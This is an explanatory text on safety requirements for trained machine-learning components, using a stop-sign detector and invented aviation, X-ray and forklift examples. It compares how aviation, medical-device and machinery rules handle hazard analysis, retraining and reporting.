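Hawkins does not give the acceptable number of missed signs, so nobody can check whether 95% is strict enough. Detectors that meet the requirement can also behave very differently. Suppose the car approaches at 15 metres per second and the camera takes ten images per second, so that each sign appears in about 53 frames. A detector that misses two or three frames of every sign meets the requirement, and the car will stop each time. If the team pools the frames of all signs, a detector can also meet it while missing one sign in twenty completely, as long as it detects the rest in every frame. With 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the car would then drive past five of them. The team needs a separate limit on how many signs, or how many frames in a row, the detector may miss.

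The limit on false reports also depends on the rest of the car. At ten frames per second, false reports in 1% of frames amount to six a minute. The car can tolerate that only if it waits for several detections before it brakes, but waiting does not help with an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

#### From safety requirements to a score

The next step is to write requirements that developers can use during training. Hawkins combines the three safety requirements into one: the detector's mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90. This common score measures both misses and false alarms. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Lowering the detector's threshold usually increases recall and reduces precision. If *p*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*, the average precision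 is

*AP* = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*.

A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The "mean" in the score's name refers to an average over several object types or overlap thresholds.

A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector meets the first safety requirement. For example, a detector might find at most 92% of the signs, draw every box perfectly and never give a false alarm. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92 and counts as 0 beyond that, so it scores 0.92 and passes. But it misses at least 8% of the signs in the test images, and the requirement allows only 5%.

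Hawkins asks the team to justify the threshold, but his check for the position of the signs would show that a box that fails the threshold also breaks the 1.2-metre limit, when the team needs to know that a box that passes stays within the limit. It would be safer to test each of the three requirements separately and use the combined score only to compare models.

A second requirement, for robustness, is that the detector must reach the same score across a range of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects partly hiding it. Hawkins divides each of these into three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3).

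#### Data requirements

The team then writes requirements for the data and compares its images with them. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, showing 43 classes of sign:

| Data requirement | What the team found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera took them, with the same resolution and comparable performance | Accepted them |
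| All signs are ones used on UK roads | Some were not | Removed those images |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | People draw most boxes by hand and can make mistakes | Trained the labellers and checked a random sample |
| Every type of sign has the same number of examples | Too few wildlife warnings and too many speed limits | Merged the wildlife warnings into one class and left out some speed limits |
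| Examples exist for every viable combination of conditions | Too few images with heavy rain | Added synthetic images |

The last requirement is much harder to meet than it looks in the table. If the team divided 52,000 images equally among 43 classes, each class would have about 1,200 images, fewer than the 1,728 combinations. Some combinations are not viable, but the team also sets aside a fifth of the images for internal testing. It would therefore have to rely heavily on synthetic images or decide which combinations matter most. The team can use the hazard analysis to make that decision, for instance by giving priority to conditions in which drivers behind the car also have trouble seeing.

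#### Choosing a model

Training a network from scratch is expensive, so the developers start with one from an automated truck and continue its training on the new images. They produce many candidates, test each on the internal test data and keep those that meet both requirements. They then choose a Pareto-optimal model from these, meaning that no other candidate has fewer misses without more false alarms, or fewer false alarms without more misses.

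Training can produce several candidate models that make different trade-offs between missed stop signs and false alarms. In an invented example, model A misses 2% of signs and gives false alarms in 0.9% of frames, model B has rates of 3% and 0.4%, and model C has rates of 4% and 0.6%. The developers can rule out C because B is better on both measures. A misses fewer signs than B but gives more false alarms, so to choose between them the developers have to decide whether driving past a stop sign or braking where there is none is worse for this car. Hawkins therefore wants developers to consider how each mistake affects the vehicle. Choosing a model is a safety decision made during training, and the people who know the hazards should take part in it.

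#### The haze test

People who did not help develop the model now collect the verification data, including extreme conditions and difficult combinations such as fog in low light with a partly hidden sign. Because fog is particularly hard for this car's camera, they also add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images to find the level at which the detector fails. In the example, the chosen model keeps a score of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

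Hawkins presents this as a test result, but Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example, call the plot illustrative. The number should therefore not be taken as a finding about a real detector. To apply it on the road, a safety engineer also needs to know how far a person can see in fog of that strength, and whether the car will meet thicker fog.

### When the fog is too thick

A simple calculation shows how such a conversion could work. Assume that a haze level of 0.5 means that half the light reaching the camera from the direction of the sign comes from the fog. In uniform fog, the share of light that gets through falls exponentially with distance. Engineers often define visibility as the distance at which only 5% gets through. The distance *d* at which the haze level reaches 0.5 is then

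*d* = *V* × ln 2 / ln 20 ≈ 0.23 *V*,

where *V* is the visibility. For the detector to work at 80 metres, as the safety requirement demands, the visibility must be at least 350 metres or so. If it drops to 100 metres, the detector meets its requirement only for signs closer than about 23 metres.

The team that trained the detector must report this limit, and the engineers responsible for the whole car must decide what to do about it. The options Hawkins lists are collecting more data, changing the design, refining the requirements, and renegotiating what the component must provide to the system.

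The developers might raise the limit by adding foggy images and retraining. But training can't enable the model to detect a sign when fog has removed all information about it from the image.

The designers could make the car slow down. If it needs half a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it can stop within 80 metres when travelling at about 20 metres per second, and within 23 metres at about 10 metres per second. They could also give the car a map of stop signs, though the map would not include a temporary sign that workers put up that morning.

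The makers could instead limit the operational design domain to visibility of at least 350 metres. The car then has to measure visibility and do something safe when fog comes down during a journey. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example of a car that hands control back to a human driver when it gets too dark for its pedestrian detector. In fog, the driver may not be able to see the sign either.

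Any of these changes can create a hazard that was not in the original analysis. A car that slows to 10 metres per second in fog, or stops at the roadside because its domain has ended, could be hit from behind. The engineers therefore have to revisit the hazard analysis of the whole car in light of the haze result. If they only adjust the detector's requirements, they may fix the missed signs but cause rear-end collisions.

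### After retraining or a change of use

If the developers retrain the detector on foggy images, they have a new function, and the old test results no longer apply. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to repeat the deployment stage every time they update a component. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to go through approval again before release.

How far back the team has to go depends on what has changed. For the stop-sign detector, a sensible division would be:

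| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining with new images | Analysis of the new data, all tests of the model, analysis of its errors, tests in the car |
| Same model on a different computer | All tests of the model on that computer, tests in the car |
| Same model in another country, vehicle or range of speeds | Everything, starting with the hazards of the whole system |
| New kind of error or incident in use | The hazard analysis first, then whatever it affects |

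The second row is easy to overlook because it involves no training. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the car's computer needs a smaller version of the software that stores the network's numbers less precisely. This can make the detector worse, so they repeat the verification on the car's computer.

After retraining, a detector can score better overall and still miss signs it used to detect. Suppose the old detector missed 50 of 1,000 test signs and the new one misses 40. The new one may have corrected 30 of the old misses and added 20 others. Engineers have to examine those 20, because they could all be signs in low sun, a condition the old detector handled well. They also have to test the detector together with the functions that use its output. Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses after an update to the software that predicts what other road users will do, because another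 function depended on those predictions.

A model's use can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. These models are very sensitive to admission criteria, which differ between hospitals and change with the number of free beds. When a hospital fills up and admits only the sickest patients to intensive care, the model is applied to a different population. Its operators need to monitor the inputs and repeat the hazard analysis if they shift substantially.

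### Too late or too early

Some engineers would object that an analysis after training comes too late, because the makers have already chosen the camera, the computer and the position of every sensor. If the analysis shows that one of these should change, the project may not be able to afford it. This is the traditional argument for starting with hazards, but there is little direct evidence about trained components. Hawkins notes that training takes a lot of computation, though neither he nor Paterson and colleagues measure the cost of a late change.

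Some changes are also much harder to make than others. Developers can change a detector's threshold in minutes, and they can retrain it without changing the car's hardware. Adding a thermal camera to a finished car requires new wiring, new software and new crash tests for the front of the vehicle. The objection applies strongly to hardware and the division of tasks between components, but only weakly to most changes within the model.

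The opposite objection is that analysts cannot know the model before it is trained. Kurd and colleagues criticised an earlier lifecycle because it required a complete specification at the start, although people use neural networks because they cannot write one. In the stop-sign example, the team listed fog as a problem condition before training, but could not have known that the limit would be 0.5. The designers of the prostate system had not listed the right hazard.

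This is a good reason to distrust early predictions about a model, but not to postpone the analysis. Knowing that fog was a problem was enough to justify the haze test, and the hazard of driving past a stop sign does not depend on any model. An early analysis should focus on what will be hard to change later. If the designers leave room for a second sensor and give the car a safe way to slow down, they will have more options when they get the test results.

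Teams can also get some results before they make the expensive decisions. Hawkins's developers already had a network from a truck, and they could have run it on foggy images from several cameras in the first weeks of the project. Its limits would have differed from those of the final detector, but if it detected almost nothing in light fog with one of the cameras, that camera would have been a poor choice for the car. If the makers first learn this when the cars are in production, their only affordable option may be to keep the cars off the road in fog.

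## Requirements in aviation, medicine and machinery

Aircraft makers have to convince a regulator that a trained component is safe before an airline may fly with it. Makers of many medical devices need a regulator's permission too, but they can get some later changes approved in advance. Makers of most industrial machines assess their own products.

| | Aviation (EU) | Medical devices (US) | Machinery (EU) |
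|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Rate how severe each failure of an aircraft function would be, and derive limits for the component | Identify hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Assess the risks of the whole machine, including foreseeable changes in its behaviour |
| After training | Convert the model's measured errors into failure probabilities and update the safety assessment | Test the model, judge the remaining risk and collect information from use | Test the safety functions and document the result |
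| Reviewer | Aviation authority | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for devices that need its clearance or approval | The maker, or an independent body for some safety functions that use machine learning |
| When the model changes | Analyse the impact and repeat the affected work | Follow a plan approved in advance, or check whether the change needs a new submission | Repeat the assessment if an unplanned change adds a hazard or raises a risk enough to need new protection |

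### From the aircraft to the training data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps the first step of aviation safety work unchanged. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list how each function of the aircraft could fail and how severe the consequences would be. The severity determines an assurance level, from A for catastrophic failures down to E for those with no effect on safety. EASA says in its March 2024 guidance that it will at first accept no trained components at levels A or B.

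Below these two levels, the developers have to provide what EASA calls learning assurance, which is planned work to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs. Ordinary software tests cannot show this. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that testers of conventional code check whether their tests have run every part of it. In a neural network every neuron contributes to every answer, so a single test achieves full coverage and reveals almost nothing.

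An invented example can show how the two kinds of work connect. A camera system warns pilots on approach if another aircraft is standing on the runway. Pilots and controllers also look out for traffic, so the analysts rate a missing warning as "major", which corresponds to level C and a limit of about 1 in 100,000 flight hours. If the runway is occupied once in 10,000 flight hours, the system may miss

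10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁴ = 10%

of occupied runways. The developers train a model that misses 4% of those in its training images. They then need an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on the training data and the error in operation. If the gap is at most 3 percentage points, the model misses no more than 7% and meets the requirement. If they can only show that it is at most 8 points, the miss rate could be 12%, which is too high.

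EASA suggests either constraining the training further to get a tighter limit or changing the system. Suppose the designers add a thermal camera that misses 20% of occupied runways. Both cameras would miss only 2.4% if their misses were independent, but still 12% if the thermal camera missed every aircraft that the first one misses. EASA therefore tells applicants to check that the errors of such duplicate parts are uncorrelated.

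The 7% is also an average. If one in ten cases of an occupied runway occurs at night in rain, the model could miss 40% of those cases and 3% of the others and still average about 7%. EASA suggests looking for the regions of the operational design domain where errors are frequent, then limiting the system's use there or changing its design. The makers might, for example, tell pilots not to rely on the warning at night in rain. The aircraft's safety assessment must then include that restriction and show that the crew can cope without the warning.

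Converting test errors into probabilities is the weakest step, and EASA acknowledges that it is difficult and needs more research. For large networks, theoretical bounds on the generalisation gap are often too loose to be useful, so developers have to rely mainly on tests.

### A standard that is still a draft

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing ED-324 (also called ARP6983) to give aircraft makers worldwide one accepted way to develop trained components. In August 2025, their committee was working through about 1,800 comments and planned to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). At the start of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

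In the August 2025 draft, as in AMLAS, the engineers responsible for the whole system supply the hazards. The draft covers only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change. For aircraft, it stops at level C, but for ground systems such as air traffic control it includes software assurance level 2, which EASA's 2024 guidance initially excludes. A supplier could therefore follow the standard and still have a component EASA would not accept.

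The draft treats a group of models and their data processing as one "machine learning constituent". Developers first train and verify the model, then implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is worried about the draft's emphasis on the development process. The FAA would rather see requirements for the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

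The FAA has a point, because a careful process can still produce a model with a dangerous weakness. In its slides, the committee partly answers this concern by calling safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". But that definition relies too heavily on measured performance, because the uncrewed aircraft that banked left towards another aircraft performed well by the measure used in training.

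Until common rules exist, both authorities handle applications individually. The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes meets existing rules. The network performs a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second proposal is meant to connect them to existing aviation rules. EASA (2026) opened a third issue of its guidance for comment until 12 August. This issue adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that operate with little or no human supervision. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains.

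### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

Makers of medical devices usually follow ISO 14971 (current edition 2019), the international standard for managing the risks of these devices. They describe the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and keep reviewing them with information from production and use. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a "hazardous situation" as the circumstances in which people are exposed to it. A hazardous situation is closer to what engineers in other fields call a hazard.

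AAMI 34971, published in 2023, explains how to apply the ISO 14971 risk management process to machine learning. It adds no requirements, but it lists causes of harm for makers to consider, such as unrepresentative data, bias, users who trust the output too much, and models that change after release. Neither document sets an acceptable level of risk, so the maker has to set one and justify it to whoever reviews the device.

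The FDA allows the maker of a device to plan changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the application for the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application for each. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024) and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected impact. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

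### A better average and more harm

Suppose a classifier examines chest X-rays and moves those with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the radiologist's queue. Some patients walk to the X-ray department, but others are too ill to move, so staff X-ray them at the bedside with a portable machine. The maker retrains the classifier under an approved plan and tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs. The numbers in this example are invented.

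| Patients | Scans | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray department | 800 | 80 (10%) | 40 (5%) |
| Bedside | 200 | 10 (5%) | 30 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 90 (9%) | 70 (7%) |

If the plan requires only that the overall miss rate must not rise, the new version passes. But a missed scan stays in its normal place in the queue, and waiting is more dangerous for the bedside patients. Suppose the delay seriously harms 2% of the department patients whose scans the classifier misses and 20% of the bedside patients. The expected number of patients harmed is then

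- old version: 80 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.20 = 3.6
- new version: 40 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.20 = 6.8

The new version makes fewer mistakes but nearly doubles the harm. A maker who applied ISO 14971 properly would notice this, because the standard combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safer plan would include this check, with a separate limit for bedside scans. The new version would then fail, and the maker could not release it under the plan.

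A separate limit for each group works only if the group has enough scans. With 20 bedside scans instead of 200, the same miss rates would give one miss for the old version and three for the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The maker should therefore set the number of scans for each group before retraining.

Each new version also needs to be compared with the one the FDA originally reviewed. If the plan instead allows the miss rate on bedside scans to rise by one percentage point from each version to the next, five updates could raise it from 5% to 10% without breaking the plan.

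The plan has to name the groups in advance, which is harder than checking them. The maker may think of age and sex but not of portable machines. Grouping the errors of each new version, as engineers do with image detectors, could reveal a group the maker missed. The maker could then add it to the risk analysis, even if the plan does not mention it.

### A forklift truck that brakes by itself

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift truck that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and brake. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise the person, and the truck does not brake. Nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure.

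Engineers who design safety functions for industrial machines often work from IEC 61508, which starts with a hazard and risk analysis of the whole installation. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how AI fits into that approach. It sorts AI technology into three classes, and existing safety standards are enough for the first. The second class requires additional methods that engineers can identify. For the third, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

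TR 5469 also sorts systems by what the AI does. In the imagined truck, a trained model decides when to brake, so it is part of the safety function. If a conventional laser scanner did the braking and the model only chose the route, the model could still affect safety, because a bad route would make the scanner intervene more often. An analyst should therefore count the interventions. If the scanner fails to stop the truck once in 10,000 interventions, a route planner that causes ten times as many interventions also causes ten times as many failures to stop.

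TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can describe methods but cannot require them. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before selling it, including hazards from the foreseeable development of "self-evolving" behaviour. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have such behaviour. Read literally, "self-evolving" is a better description of a truck that keeps learning than of one whose detector no longer changes after training. But a fixed detector can also miss a worker, so it would make more sense to decide whether a component needs independent review based on how it got its behaviour and what happens if it fails.

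### Article 9 and its new dates

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider foreseeable misuse, and take measures against the risks. They must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and use later monitoring data to look for further risks. Article 9 doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could use STPA, a guide-word analysis or both.

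The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which the Council approved on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Article 9 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. It applies from 2 August 2028 to products that are covered by other EU safety laws but remain directly subject to the article.

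Machinery is no longer among those products. According to Ståhl and Romani, the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead. They fear that workers will lack protection in the meantime, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude braking systems like the forklift's. By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes only postpone the problem.

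The gap that worries Ståhl and Romani is only partial, because the truck's maker will have to carry out a risk assessment from January 2027 whatever the Commission does. But the maker may have no specific duty to examine the training data, which is where the assessment of a trained detector most needs detail.

The AI Act similarly applies to aviation through aviation law, and EASA (2026) presents its proposed specifications as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

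### Whether learning may continue in use

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that certified systems may not learn during operation. Developers have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. A change to the computer that runs the model also requires an analysis of which assurance work to repeat.

The change control plans that the FDA authorises can cover updates that software makes automatically, if they stay within the authorised limits. The AI Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The Machinery Regulation allows self-evolving behaviour, but this behaviour must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space.

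A limit on movement is easier to enforce than a limit on errors. A simple program can stop a robot arm at a boundary, whatever the model has learned. Detecting that an X-ray classifier has started to miss disease in patients scanned at the bedside requires the correct diagnoses, which may arrive weeks later. For such a classifier, the aviation approach of testing every version before release is safer. It delays improvements, but an authorised plan can keep the delay short.

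### How much of the model's inside needs explaining

EASA's requirements are the most demanding. Engineers and certifiers need enough insight to justify the model's behaviour, and pilots or controllers need explanations they can use during operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues list heatmaps and extracted rules among the possible techniques. Where full insight is impossible, developers have to add other safety measures.

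The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position than EASA. In Halldale, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or trace their processing. Applied consistently, this would exclude most deep networks that interpret images, including any that work better than the systems they replace. EASA's position is easier to defend for functions at level C or below, where the surrounding system can compensate for an error. A heatmap may show that the runway camera responded to a puddle, but not how often this will happen.

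The FDA's guidance on change plans focuses on data, tests and information for users. The AI Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving control systems to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. Investigators could use these data to see what the forklift's detector reported before the accident, but not why its training led it to miss the worker.

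### Which hazards makers must report

Aviation rules require manufacturers to report potentially unsafe conditions, normally within 72 hours of identifying them, even if no incident has occurred. The aviation authority then decides whether the condition is unsafe and can order a correction for every aircraft of that type. EASA also wants applicants to decide before release which data to record, including data on near misses, and which thresholds should trigger an investigation.

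The AI Act's reporting duty is narrower because it covers only serious incidents, in which harm or serious disruption has already occurred. If an operator stopped a machine-learning controller from overpressurising a gas pipe, the provider would have to consider the event in its own monitoring but would not have to report it as a serious incident. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers have to inform the authorities if a machine they have sold presents a risk.

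In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose the X-ray classifier's specification requires only that it find 90% of collapsed lungs. The new version finds 93%, so the maker could argue that nothing has malfunctioned even though it misses 15% of bedside cases. That argument would be much harder to make if the specification also set a limit on missed cases in bedside scans.
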